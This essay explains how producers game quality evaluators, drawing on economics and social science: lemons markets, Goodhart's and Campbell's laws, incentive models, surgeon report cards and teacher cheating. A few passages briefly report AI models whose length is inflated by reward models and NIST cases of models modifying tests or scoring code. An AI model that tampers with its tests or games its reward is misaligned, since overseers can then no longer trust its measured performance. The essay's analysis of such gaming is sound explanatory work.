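# How producers game quality evaluators, and what can be done about it

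## What does it mean to game a quality evaluator?

Gaming a quality evaluator means raising the score it gives a piece of work without improving the work to match. The evaluator may be a person, such as an examiner who marks scripts, an institution, such as a laboratory that measures car exhaust, or a computer program, such as a language model that grades another model's answers. The producer is whoever makes the work. True quality is what the people who rely on the score care about, including whatever the evaluator cannot see. Economists, social scientists and computer scientists have all studied the gap between scores and true quality, often under different names.

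### Markets without a score

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, used the example of used cars for simplicity rather than realism. An owner who has driven a car for a year has a good idea whether it is sound or a "lemon" (a bad car). A buyer cannot tell, so good cars and lemons have to sell at the same price.

In a dollar version of his model, cars are worth anything from $0 to $2,000 to their owners, with every value equally common, and each car is worth 50% more to a buyer. If both sides could see what each car was worth, and the buyers had enough money, every car would be sold. The average car is worth $1,000 to its owner and $1,500 to a buyer, so a sale would create $500 of value on average. If only the owners know what their cars are worth, then at a price of $1,000, anyone whose car is worth more than that keeps it. The cars still on offer are worth an average of $500 to their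 owners and $750 to a buyer, so no buyer who understands this will pay $1,000. If the price drops to $750, the best of the remaining cars leave the market too, and the average car on offer is now worth about $560 to a buyer. Whatever the price, a buyer can expect to get at most three quarters of it back in value, so nobody trades.

Dishonest sellers do more damage than the money they cheat buyers out of, because they drive out honest business that would have benefited both sides. Akerlof also noticed that sellers have little incentive to improve their goods when buyers judge by the market average, because an improvement raises the average for everyone and the seller who made it keeps little of the gain.

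An evaluator can fix both faults. An inspector who valued each car correctly and published the result would revive the trade and ensure that the person selling a good car got the reward for it. Akerlof listed several institutions that do part of this job, including guarantees, brand names, licences and diplomas. He added that a body that certifies quality must be credible for its certificates to be worth anything.

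The buyer of a lemon eventually finds out, but buyers of many other goods and services never do. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, called these "credence goods". The term added a class to an older classification, which Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, illustrate with petrol (everyone knows what it is), clothes (the buyer inspects them first) and wine (the buyer learns by drinking it). Car repairs and medical treatment are credence goods. A driver whose car runs again cannot tell whether it needed a new engine or a turn of a screw. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020) describe the problem more broadly, saying that buyers often cannot verify the type or quality of the service they received, even after consuming it.

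An earlier survey by Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, collects some signs that sellers use this advantage. In one Swiss study, the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. A survey for the US Department of Transportation estimated that more than half of car repairs were unnecessary. The Swiss comparison is only suggestive, because doctors' families may differ from other people in health as well as knowledge.

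Theorists disagree about how far competition can solve the problem. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, experts have reason to behave honestly if customers are alike, if going to a second expert after the diagnosis isn't worth the cost, and if either the customer can verify which service he got or the expert is legally liable for inadequate treatment. In *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, Chiu and Karni (2020) let customers differ in their patience and in what it costs them to shop around, and found no equilibrium without fraud. The assumptions differ, so both results can be right. But verification and liability both require someone who can tell good work from bad, and for many credence goods that has to be an evaluator.

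### The producer, the evaluator and the user of the score

Suppose a city council pays a consultant for a report on whether a new tram line would reduce traffic. The councillors cannot judge the report themselves, and may still be unable to ten years later, because traffic depends on much besides trams. They send it to a reviewer, who gives up to 50 points for clarity and up to 50 for citations. The reviewer counts the citations and checks that they are complete, but does not open the sources to see whether they support the claims. Whether they do is the reviewer's blind spot, an aspect of true quality that the evaluator does not detect. The consultant is the producer, the reviewer is the evaluator, and the council is the user of the score.

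At first the arrangement may work quite well. Consultants who have done the reading tend to cite more fully and write more clearly because they know the subject, so a high score is decent evidence of sound research, even though the reviewer never looked at the research. The council is relying on a correlation between what the reviewer checks and what the council wants.

Then the council announces that future contracts will go to the consultants with the highest scores. The reviewer works as before, but a consultant now has a reason to want citations even if he hasn't read the sources. A week spent reading them would raise his score, but so would an afternoon with a search engine, which is less work. The score is useful to the council because it sorts consultants, and for the same reason consultants now benefit from raising it. How hard a consultant tries will depend on the stakes, meaning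 how much he gains from a higher score.

### Improvement, gaming, fraud and tampering

A producer can aim for a higher score without gaming the evaluator. If the consultant rewrites his unclear paragraphs, rechecks the sources, drops the claims that do not hold up and documents the rest, his score rises because the report is better. The council hoped for this when it tied contracts to scores.

Suppose instead that the consultant adds sixty real studies of tram lines to his footnotes without reading them, and polishes the summary in the hours he would have spent checking his traffic forecast. The reviewer's count of studies is correct, and the consultant has broken no rule. This is gaming in its simplest form, because the score goes up while the forecast is no more reliable, and perhaps less.

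Fraud involves deceit about the facts, as when the consultant invents a study or reports a passenger survey he never carried out. It does not need an evaluator. A mechanic who charges for a part he did not fit is defrauding his customer, even if nobody scores his work. The border between fraud and gaming is not sharp, though. A footnote implies that the source supports the sentence, so a consultant who cites a study he knows found the opposite comes close to making a false statement.

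Tampering means interfering with the scoring process instead of changing the work. For example, the consultant gets into the reviewer's spreadsheet and changes a score of 62 to 92.

In a loose sense, fraud and tampering are also gaming when a producer uses them to raise a score, since quality does not rise with it. People fail to distinguish the four partly for that reason, and partly because the council sees only a higher score in each case. They are worth separating because different checks expose them. A letter to the supposed journal would reveal the invented study, and a log of changes to the spreadsheet would reveal the altered mark. Neither check would catch the padded bibliography, because everything in it is real. To find the padding, somebody has to do the part of the review that the reviewer skipped.

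### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Two well-known statements describe what happens to a measure under this sort of pressure. Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, made the first in a 1975 paper on monetary policy for a Reserve Bank of Australia conference. The Bank had found a stable statistical relation between the amount of money people held, their incomes and interest rates, and had relied on it in setting policy, but the relation broke down within a couple of years. Goodhart concluded that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The version that most people quote came later, from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing about examinations and audit in British universities. FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry on research practice, gives her 1997 wording as "when a measure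 becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Her statement is broader and blunter than his. Goodhart was describing a tendency in statistical relations, and had no particular producer in mind who was trying to deceive the Bank.

The psychologist Donald Campbell did have such people in mind. His *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) proposed what he called pessimistic laws, "at least for the U.S. scene". The more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more apt the indicator will be "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Strathern's slogan covers only the first of these claims, that the indicator becomes less informative. The second is that the activity being measured gets worse.

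Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal, but his anecdotes illustrate the distinctions drawn above. American police departments came under pressure to raise their clearance rate, the proportion of crimes solved. Some officers tampered with the record by leaving complaints off the books until they had solved them. Others offered burglars lighter sentences for confessing to a string of earlier burglaries, and the sociologist whose fieldwork Campbell drew on believed that many of those confessions were false. In a milder case, an employment office rated its staff on the number of people they placed. The staff made real placements, so they committed no fraud, but they gamed the measure by concentrating on the easiest cases and neglecting the people who most needed help.

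In Texarkana, private contractors taught children who had fallen behind at school, for a fee that depended on each child's gain in test scores. The contractors taught the answers to questions on the final test. When this came out, they replied that the agreed goal was a higher score on that test, and that they had delivered it. A definition of gaming needs the idea of true quality because nobody can game a score that is itself the goal. The schools wanted children who could read and calculate, whatever the contract measured, and most observers thought the affair scandalous. They were less sure about coaching on similar questions from other tests, which was still debated when Campbell wrote.

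Campbell also gave an example of how stakes affect corruption. Chicago surrounded its elections with elaborate safeguards and its census with very few, yet people there trusted the census figures more than the vote counts. Campbell thought they were right, because votes decided who got jobs, money and power, while until recently hardly anyone had used the census for political decisions, so hardly anyone had bothered to corrupt it.

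### Four ways for a measure to fail

"Goodhart's law" has since come to refer to several mechanisms. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four. In the paper, a "regulator" has a goal it cannot observe, so it acts on a measure instead. In the tram example, the regulator is the council.

- *Regressional*: picking the highest scores also picks the scores with the largest errors in their favour, so the winning report is probably good, but not as good as its score.
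- *Extremal*: a relation that holds among ordinary cases fails among extreme ones, as when forty citations are the mark of a careful report and four hundred are not.
- *Causal*: the regulator intervenes and breaks the link between measure and goal, as the council would if it handed every consultant the same ready-made bibliography.
- *Adversarial*: somebody else, with aims of his own, acts on his knowledge of how the regulator will choose.

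Only the adversarial variant requires a strategic producer. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the regressional variant with a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. The team will end up with some tall players who are not very good, even though no player tried to fool the scouts. A team that knows this can at least lower its expectations by the right amount. Extremal failures are harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply, outside the range that anyone has observed.

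A strategic producer can deliberately trigger any of the other mechanisms, for example by pushing his work into the extreme region where the measure fails or by seeking out errors that favour him. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that the same act can fall into different categories depending on who commits it. Altering pupils' marks is a causal case if the teacher who does it uses the marks to judge learning, and an adversarial case if someone else uses them to judge the teacher.

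They also distinguish producers whose aims already conflicted with the regulator's from producers whose aims were changed by the reward. They call the second case the cobra effect, after a story, possibly untrue, about British officials in India who paid for dead cobras and found that people had begun to breed them. In their notation, the producer's new goal is his old goal plus the regulator's metric. Our consultant may have started out wanting only to write good reports. Once contracts depend on the score, he also wants points, and the two goals diverge where the reviewer can't detect flaws.

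The harm from gaming a measure depends partly on how often very large gaps occur between the measure and the goal. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that this frequency determines whether excessive pressure on the measure is merely useless or makes things worse.

### Gaming without intent

Producers can game an evaluator without knowing it, because selection alone can have the same effect as deliberate gaming. For example, a council might hire a hundred consultants who have never seen the reviewer's scoring sheet, which rewards citations. Out of habit, half of them cite sparingly and half cite everything they can, but both groups are equally careful with their evidence. Each year the council rehires the fifty with the highest scores, and they train fifty newcomers to work the same way. After a few years, nearly every report has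 a very long bibliography and the average score has risen, but the research has not improved.

Something similar can happen when an AI model is trained using a reward model, a program that scores its answers, because the process favours whatever scores well. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes how. If informative answers tend to be both good and long, the reward model may learn to treat length as a sign of quality, and selecting on its scores will then yield longer answers that are no better. The researchers did not expect active manipulation from their 2022 models because they thought the models were too weak for it. By November 2025, NIST, the US standards institute, could cite evaluators who had caught models modifying the tests or the scoring code, which is tampering in the sense used above.

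NIST does not try to settle whether a model in such a case understood that it was doing something wrong. In its view, what matters for a measurement's validity is whether the solution violated the evaluator's intent. Likewise, the council learns too little about trams from a padded report, whether the consultant padded it deliberately or out of habit. The producer's intent does matter for blame and for what happens after the evaluator changes the test. If the reviewer begins to open ten of the sources in each report, consultants who pad out of habit will carry on until the next round of hiring removes some of them, while one who pads to win the contract will try to find out which ten the reviewer opens.

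## Why does a score say less once producers aim at it?

Campbell warned that when decisions depend on a measure, the work it measures can get worse and the measure can become less informative. Either can happen without the other, and economists have modeled each.

### Effort goes where the evaluator looks

The usual example is a teacher whose pay depends on her pupils' test results. Supporters of such pay expect her to work harder, while opponents expect her to drill the basic skills the tests cover and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and her pupils' speech and writing. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) presents a model in which either side can be right.

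A worker in this model divides her effort among several tasks. Her employer values all of them but measures only some, and pays a fixed wage plus a commission on each measure. She adds effort to each task until the extra commission would no longer make up for the extra effort. The employer foresees this and chooses the commissions that maximize the value of the work minus the pay she needs to make up for her effort and for the risk of an unreliable measure.

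Suppose that tests measure basic skills and that nothing measures higher-order thinking. The best commission on test results is then

commission = (B₁ − B₂*d*) / (1 + *N*)

B₁ is the value to the school of an extra hour of drill in basic skills, and B₂ is the value of an extra hour spent teaching thinking. Each extra hour of drill takes *d* hours away from teaching thinking. *N* grows with the randomness of the test results and the teacher's dislike of risk. If B₁ is $10, B₂ is $15 and *d* is 0.4, the top of the fraction is 10 − 6 = 4, and a modest bonus makes sense. If *d* is 0.8, the top is 10 − 12 = −2, and the school should pay no bonus, even if its tests measure basic skills perfectly.

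The same formula covers the supporters' case. If preparing a good reading lesson also makes it easier to teach essay writing, *d* is negative, and the bonus should be larger than the value of basic skills alone would justify.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that the best contract can be one with no bonus at all. They noticed that homeowners rarely offer builders a bonus for finishing on time, though delays are common and can be very disruptive. Suppose a builder divides his hours between speed, which the homeowner can measure, and care, which she can't. He finds both equally tiring, he is content to work a certain number of hours without a bonus, and a job done without any care is worthless. On a flat fee, he works those hours and divides them as the homeowner asks, since he has no reason to prefer one task. If she adds even a small bonus for speed, every hour of care costs him part of it,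 so he spends all his time on speed and she gets nothing of value.

The result is this extreme because the builder has no preference between the two tasks. A builder who took pride in his joinery would need a larger bonus before he abandoned it. But even in milder cases, a bonus for one task draws effort away from the other. This suggests that one way to encourage work that nobody can measure is to pay less for the work that competes with it. Another way is to split the job. A school could have one teacher drill basic skills for a bonus and another teach thinking on a fixed salary.

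Firms seem to pay people roughly as the model predicts. When Holmstrom and Milgrom wrote, fast-food franchisees paid royalties of at most 10% of sales and kept the rest, while the managers of company-owned restaurants in the same chains typically had no explicit incentive pay. A franchisee owns the business, so she has reason to protect its long-term value, whereas a hired manager on a high commission might run it down to improve this year's figures. This pattern supports the model but doesn't prove it, because firms also have other reasons to pay flat salaries.

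*Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström's Nobel lecture (2016), describes a still simpler version, in which a worker can raise one performance figure either by doing the job or by manipulating the figure, which has no value. For example, suppose that each unit of real work is worth $1 to the employer, and that *e* units of either activity cost the worker *e*²/2 dollars. If the employer pays the full $1 per unit, the worker does one unit of each. The real work is worth $1, but the two activities together cost him $1, so compensating him for the manipulation uses up the whole gain from the real work. If the employer pays 50 cents per unit, the worker does half a unit of each, which leaves a gain of 25 cents, the most that any rate can achieve.

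Holmström's main example is the American bank Wells Fargo, which gave branch managers strong incentives to sell more products to existing customers and measured their performance daily. As the bank tightened its sales goals, some managers opened accounts without the customers' knowledge. The accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million, and it paid $185 million in penalties. He also cites the public schools of Atlanta, where an investigation found that 44 of 56 schools had cheated on a 2009 test and that 178 teachers and principals had corrected pupils' answers. These are cases of fraud and tampering, so they illustrate what people will do under pressure better than ordinary gaming. Holmström thinks the argument over testing is less about cheating than about drawbacks such as teaching to the test.

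### Can a score reward the right kind of effort?

In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2019) worked out when an evaluator can choose measures and weights that make honest work the best way to get a high score.

They use the example of a student whose grade depends on a test and on homework. She can study, which raises both marks, or she can cheat on the test or copy her homework from the internet, each of which raises only one. Suppose an hour of study adds 2 points to each mark, while an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework. If only the test counts, she will cheat. If the teacher adds the two marks together, she will study, because an hour of study brings 4 points and an hour of either shortcut brings 3, even though studying isn't the fastest way to raise either mark.

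Suppose instead that an hour of study adds only 1 point to each mark. Twenty minutes of cheating and twenty minutes of copying then produce the same marks as the hour of study. No weighting of the marks can make the student study, because cheating and copying always get her the same marks in less time.

In this example, some weighting of the marks makes study the student's best choice only if two fractions, one for each mark, sum to at least 1. Each fraction is what an hour of study adds to the mark divided by what an hour of the matching shortcut adds. Such a weighting exists when the fractions are 2/3 and 2/3, but not when they are 1/3 and 1/3. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove a general version for any number of activities and measures. If a producer can replace the desired effort with a smaller amount of other effort without lowering any measure, no rule that rewards higher measures will induce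 the desired effort. Otherwise, a weighted sum of the measures will induce it, and more complicated rules add nothing.

In the tram council's case, an afternoon with a search engine and a day of polishing might produce everything the reviewer would notice in a report that took a week of reading. If so, shifting points between clarity and citations won't get consultants to do the reading. The reviewer would have to look at something that reading improves and the shortcuts don't. Even where good weights exist, choosing them requires knowing how much each shortcut achieves, and the people who use the shortcuts tend to know that best.

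### Scores mix quality with skill at gaming

The council also wants to know which consultants to hire, and that depends on how they differ from one another. In *Muddled Information*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) studied people who differ both in what they would do if nobody were judging them and in how easily they can do more to impress. As the stakes rise, an observer learns more about their gaming ability and less about their natural behaviour.

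A companion paper, *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019), gives some examples. A search engine wants to rank websites by relevance, but their owners differ in their skill at search engine optimisation and how much they care about it. A shopping site wants to show which products satisfy customers, but some sellers are more willing than others to pay for fake reviews. In both cases a high score may come from a good product or from a producer who is good at getting high scores, and the user can't tell which.

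A small version of the model shows how large the loss can be. A consultant's score is his natural quality plus the points he adds by gaming. Quality and gaming skill vary independently, each with a variance of 1. Adding *e* points by gaming costs a consultant with skill *g* *e*²/(2*g*), so each point costs more than the last, and skilled gamers pay less for the same number of points. Users pay *k* for each unit of quality they infer, so *k* represents the stakes. They infer *b* extra units of quality from each extra point of score.

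Each extra point therefore earns the consultant *kb* and costs him *e*/*g*, so he stops adding points when the two are equal, at *e* = *gkb*. His score is then his quality plus *kb* times his gaming skill, *g*.

Users know how scores and quality go together in the market as a whole, and they choose *b* to predict quality as well as a straight-line rule can. The best slope is the covariance of quality and score divided by the variance of the score. The covariance is 1, because gaming skill is unrelated to quality. The variance is 1 from quality plus *k*²*b*² from gaming. So

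*b* = 1 / (1 + *k*²*b*²)

*b* appears on the right because consultants respond to how much users trust the score, and users respond to how much consultants game. In this example, *b* is also the share of the variation in quality that the score explains. The table adds the assumption that average gaming skill is 2.

| Stakes (*k*) | Share of variation explained (*b*) | Reward per point (*kb*) | Average points gained by gaming | Average cost of gaming |
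|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

Between the last two rows, the stakes rise fivefold but the reward for each point only doubles, because users trust the score less. Their distrust limits gaming but doesn't stop it, and *b* falls towards zero as the stakes keep rising.

Of four consultants, two have a natural quality of 4 and two have 6. In each pair, one has a gaming skill of 1 and the other has 3. At *k* = 2, gaming adds as many points as the consultant has skill, so the weaker pair score 5 and 7 and the better pair score 7 and 9. The council can correctly identify the best and worst scorers. It cannot tell the two in the middle apart and will treat both as average, although one is a good researcher who barely games and the other is a poor researcher who games well.

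If all consultants had the same gaming skill, say 2, they would all add the same number of points, and the council could subtract those points to find each consultant's exact quality. But the gaming would waste more, because users who can trust the differences between scores reward them in full. At *k* = 2 each consultant would add 4 points at a cost of 4, against an average cost of 1 in the table, and none would gain on the others. Higher scores all round therefore don't prove that a score has become less informative. Scores lose information because some producers can inflate them at lower cost than others.

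The same stakes do more harm in some groups than in others. Frankel and Kartik show that the damage depends on the stakes multiplied by the spread of gaming skill and divided by the spread of natural quality. Gaming therefore damages a score less among applicants of mixed quality than on a shortlist of people who are all good, where differences in gaming skill count for more.

How much a score reveals also depends on whether good producers are better at gaming it. Frankel and Kartik expect this to be true of school tests, since wealthier families can pay for both a better education and more test preparation. They think the opposite is plausible for online sellers, because someone who buys fake reviews may also skimp on the product. If a shopping site kept rewarding such sellers heavily for their ratings, a higher rating could eventually indicate a worse product.

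### The lemons problem returns

Buyers are hardly better off with an evaluator than without one if its score explains little of the variation in quality. In Akerlof's example, cars were worth up to $2,000 to their owners and 50% more to buyers, but none were sold when buyers couldn't tell them apart. Now suppose an inspector scores the cars, and those scored as worth $1,000 to their owners have true values spread evenly over a range around that figure.

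If the band is narrow, say from $900 to $1,100, all the cars sell. Every owner will sell at $1,100, and the average car is worth $1,500 to a buyer. Suppose that gaming widens the band, so that cars with the same score are now worth anywhere from $400 to $1,600 to their owners. Some owners won't sell for less than $1,600, but the average car is still worth only $1,500 to buyers, so they won't pay that much. The price has to drop to $1,200. At that price, the cars on offer are worth an average of $800 to their owners and $1,200 to buyers, and the owners of the best third keep their cars. In general, all the cars sell as long as the best is worth no more than three times the worst.

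We can calculate the width of the band from the gaming example. If the score explains a share *b* of the variation, the band extends $1,000 × √(1 − *b*) on either side of the middle. All the cars with this score sell while *b* is at least 0.75. About 77% of them sell at *k* = 1, where *b* is 0.68, 41% at *k* = 2, and 12% at *k* = 10. The calculation is rough because it holds the stakes fixed, whereas a good score would be worth less to sellers once buyers became scarce. Still, the market fails gradually, and the best cars at each score leave it first.

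Sellers also gain little by improving their goods, which was Akerlof's other problem. If a consultant's research ability improves by one unit, his score rises by one point, and users pay him *kb* for it instead of *k*. At *k* = 10, he receives a fifth of what the improvement is worth to them. He would receive the same for a point gained by padding his bibliography. Of the four consultants above, the council underrates only the good researcher who barely games, so he has the most reason to look for a client who knows his work.

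### When is gaming tolerable?

The assumption so far has been that users don't care about gaming skill, but sometimes they should. A firm hiring someone to improve its search rankings, for example, would want to know which applicants are good at that. Frankel and Kartik (2020), in slides for a talk on the companion paper, point out that their conclusions reverse if the user of the score mainly wants to find people with high gaming ability. They also note that a score deserves more weight if the effort to raise it is productive.

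If, in the worked example, half of every point a consultant adds to his score reflects a real improvement in his work, the score explains at least eight ninths of the variation in quality, whatever the stakes. At very high stakes it explains nearly all of it, because the consultants who are best at raising their scores then also do the best work. If only a tenth of each added point is real, the share explained can fall to about a third. How well the score tracks quality therefore depends a good deal on how much the effort to raise it also improves the work, and only evidence from the field in question can establish that.

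Some good evidence comes from Brazil. *Stakes and Signals* (Reyes, Riehl and Xu, 2024) studies a national exam called the ENEM, which began as a way to inform the public about how well high schools performed. Between 2009 and 2017, the country's federal universities, which are free and highly selective, switched in different years from their own entrance exams to the ENEM. Since most Brazilians go to college near home, pupils in some states took the exam with little to gain from it, while similar pupils in other states took it for a place at a top university. The study compares the changes across states as the universities switched, among pupils who were likely to take the exam in either case.

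Higher stakes widened the gap in average scores between private and public schools by about 10%. The gains were especially large at private schools whose curriculum was geared to exam preparation, as critics of such exams would predict. Yet the scores also became more informative, as their correlation with whether students stayed in college and graduated rose by roughly 10 to 30%, depending on the measure. The correlation also rose among students on the same degree programme, so the increase did not come only from better scores getting people into places where graduation was easier.

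The answers to individual questions suggest why. Private-school pupils improved across a wide range of skills that school and college courses also teach, and they tended to improve most on the skills that best predicted success in college. Much of what they did to raise their scores seems to have been learning. The low-stakes exam was also an imperfect measure of ability, since pupils with nothing at stake may do badly because they aren't trying.

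The result may not hold in other settings. The evidence on earnings was inconclusive because the students were still too early in their careers. Reyes and colleagues also cite many studies of tests used to judge schools and teachers, which find that teachers respond by teaching narrow skills and that higher scores on these tests are not always matched on others. Pupils who learn more for an entrance exam take that knowledge to college, but a teacher whose job depends on this year's results need not care whether the learning lasts. Even in Brazil, the more informative score came with greater inequality, which a university may care about as much as accuracy.

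Gaming may also be tolerable for a humbler reason, which is that a poor score is better than none. In the original example, where gaming adds nothing to quality, a user who ignores the score and assumes that every consultant is average makes an average squared error of 1. One who uses the score with the right discount makes an error of 1 − *b*, which is 0.5 at *k* = 2 and still only 0.8 at *k* = 10. Frankel and Kartik prove that a properly discounted score always beats ignoring the score in their model. (A user who can commit to a rule in advance does better still by giving the score somewhat less weight than that.)

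The discount is essential, however. If users at *k* = 2 subtract the average inflation but otherwise treat each point as if nobody gamed, consultants respond to the larger reward by gaming more. The squared error then rises to 4, four times what it would be if users ignored the scores.

*The Test-Optional Puzzle* (Dessein, Frankel and Kartik, 2025) makes a related argument about American colleges that let applicants withhold their test scores. A college that requires the scores can still decide how to use them, so under a broad set of assumptions, requiring them never leaves the college worse off in terms of its own aims. The argument does not count the money and time that applicants spend on preparation, and neither does Frankel and Kartik's measure of accuracy.

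Frankel and Kartik always give the score some weight, while Holmstrom and Milgrom sometimes advise paying nothing for it, because they make different assumptions about quality. Frankel and Kartik's producers have a fixed natural quality, so gaming can make that quality harder to judge but can't lower it. Holmstrom and Milgrom's builder decides how good the job will be while he is working for the bonus, and the bonus can lead him to do it badly.

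Whether the tram council should keep using the scores depends on what its consultants would otherwise do with the time they spend gaming them. If they pad their bibliographies in an evening they would have spent watching television, the council loses some information, but it should still use the scores and give them less weight. If the padding takes up the week they would have spent checking the traffic forecast, the council might get better reports by paying a flat fee and not ranking anyone.

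## How do producers tune work to the score and hide the rest?

The tram consultant who pads his bibliography adds something the reviewer counts. Producers can also leave the work as it is and change what reaches the evaluator. They may turn away cases that would lower their average, alter the results, behave differently during a test, pay for praise or leave out an awkward fact. Economists have measured most of these techniques in use, and the people harmed are not always those who rely on the score.

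### Taking only the easy cases

In December 1990, New York State began publishing each hospital's death rate for heart bypass surgery. It added rates for individual surgeons in 1992, and Pennsylvania published both hospital and surgeon rates late that year. Supporters of these "report cards" expected them to guide patients to the best surgeons and give the others a reason to improve.

Surgeons who operate on very sick people lose more patients, so both states adjusted the death rates for how ill the patients had been. But an analyst can adjust only for what is in the records, and a surgeon who has examined the patient knows more than that. Suppose the records show who has diabetes but not how severe it is. Half of the diabetic patients have a mild form and half a severe one, and the operation's death rate is 2% for the mild cases and 6% for the severe ones. The analyst expects any surgeon's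 diabetic patients to have a death rate of 4%. A surgeon who accepts only the mild cases has a rate of 2% and seems twice as good as the average. A colleague who takes the patients he refused has a rate of 6% and seems dangerous, though she may be just as skilled.

Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, point out that surgeons would have reasons to avoid sick patients even if the analysts knew everything. Good surgeons probably differ from mediocre ones mainly on the hard cases, so a mediocre surgeon who operates on fairly healthy people is hard to tell from a good one. Many surgeons also do so few operations that a handful of unlucky deaths can put them at the bottom of the list, and that would hurt their reputations more than equally good luck would help.

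Dranove and colleagues studied how surgeons responded, using records from 1987 to 1994 of elderly patients on Medicare, the US public health insurance programme. They measured how ill patients were by the length and cost of their hospital stays in the previous year. After the report cards came out, bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania were 3.7 to 5.3% less ill than they would otherwise have been, judging by the change among bypass patients in other states. The range reflects different measures of illness and different assumptions about when the report cards took effect.

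Surgeons cannot choose which patients are admitted with heart attacks, because most people who survive the first minutes end up in the nearest hospital whether or not the state publishes death rates. These patients did not become healthier in New York and Pennsylvania relative to other states. This suggests that the bypass patients were not healthier because of a general improvement in the health of elderly people with heart disease in those states.

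The same group also made it possible to follow people whom surgeons might have turned away. Heart attack patients who had not been in hospital the year before had more bypass operations once the report cards appeared. Those who had been in hospital, and so were probably sicker, had no more bypasses than before and fewer angioplasties, in which a doctor widens the artery with a small balloon. Among these patients, the share who returned to hospital with heart failure within a year rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from 9.4%, and the share who returned with another heart attack rose by about half a point, from 5.5%. Their death rate rose significantly in one version of the analysis but not in another.

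Looking only at people who had the operation would suggest a success, because their death rate within a year fell by about one percentage point. Earlier studies of New York had found a similar fall and credited it to better surgery, but Dranove and colleagues think the surgeons were operating on healthier people. They cite a survey in which 63% of heart surgeons said they had accepted only healthier candidates because of the report cards, and 59% of cardiologists said it had become harder to find a surgeon for the severely ill.

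The report cards did some good. Very sick heart attack patients became more likely to be treated in teaching hospitals, which probably had better surgeons on average. The data cover at most the first four years, which is too short for many weak surgeons to have improved or left the field. Over that period, the measured death rate fell, but the care of heart patients as a whole got worse and cost more.

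Campbell's employment office used the same technique when it found jobs for the people who were easiest to place. A developer also uses it when entering many versions of an AI model for a leaderboard and publishing only the best result. It is hard to prove that any one producer is using the technique. For example, a surgeon who declines a frail patient may be protecting his rating, or he may sincerely believe the operation is too risky.

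### Altering the result

Even if a surgeon chooses his patients carefully, the deaths on his report card are real. Some teachers in Chicago went further and changed the answers on their pupils' tests. Such tampering leaves a different kind of evidence than choosing patients does.

The city's schools used a multiple-choice test of reading and mathematics. After the exam, staff "cleaned" the answer sheets by erasing stray pencil marks and darkening faint ones, which gave them a good opportunity to change answers. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) looked for signs of such changes in pupils' answers to each question, using tests from grades three to seven between 1993 and 2000.

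Jacob and Levitt expected cheating by teachers to leave two traces. Scores should rise sharply in the year of the cheating and then rise little or fall the year after, because the pupils had not learned anything extra. The answers should also show unusual patterns. The quickest way to cheat is to fill in the same run of questions for many pupils, which leaves a block of identical answers. Jacob and Levitt estimated how likely each pupil was to give each answer from the pupil's background and scores in other years, then searched every class for the shared block least likely to have arisen by chance. They also looked for classes that did well on hard questions and badly on easy ones.

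Neither trace is enough by itself to show cheating. Scores fluctuate from year to year, and a class that has spent months on fractions may well give similar answers about fractions. But in ordinary classes the two traces are largely unrelated, so researchers can predict how many classes will show both by coincidence. Among the classes with the most suspicious answers, far more than predicted also had suspicious scores. From this excess, Jacob and Levitt estimated that cheating occurred in 3.4 to 5.6% of classrooms a year, depending on how extreme a class had to be to count.

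They later checked the method directly. In spring 2002 the school system let them choose more than a hundred classrooms for a second test, given a few weeks after the first under conditions that prevented teachers from cheating. In the classes they most suspected, reading scores had risen by 28.8 points since the previous year, about twice the city average of 14.3. On the second test the gain shrank to 12.6 points. They had also picked classes with large gains and ordinary-looking answers, which they thought had good teachers. Their gain was 20.6 points on the first test and 21.1 on the second.

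The method misses a lot of cheating, so the estimate is a minimum. Jacob and Levitt tested the method by changing some answers in their own data. It detected fewer than 60% of cases when they corrected six answers for half of the pupils in a class, and 4% when they corrected three answers for a quarter of the pupils. When they instead simulated a good teacher who raised scores by six questions for half the class, the method wrongly flagged her only 2% of the time.

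They also left out a milder practice that seemed to be common. In many classes, nearly every answer sheet ended in a long string of the same letter. The test had no penalty for wrong answers, so filling in the blanks could only help. If the teacher filled them in after the exam, it was tampering. But a teacher could say she had told her pupils to mark "C" for any question they did not reach, which would be gaming that many people consider sensible exam technique.

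Cheating rose with the stakes. From 1996, Chicago put schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their pupils reached the national norm in reading, and required pupils in some grades to reach a minimum score to move up. By the strictest definition, about 1.1% of classes cheated on any given test. In classes whose past results were one standard deviation below the mean, the probation policy added 0.43 percentage points to that rate and the promotion rule added about 0.65. In classes one standard deviation above the mean, cheating did not change significantly. These incentives were fairly mild, since the city threatened to replace the staff of elementary schools on probation but did not do so during those years, and the promotion rule did not affect teachers' pay.

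Teachers also seem to have cheated less when it took more effort. Classes that combined two grades, and so took two different tests, were much less likely to show signs of cheating.

### Behaving well only during the test

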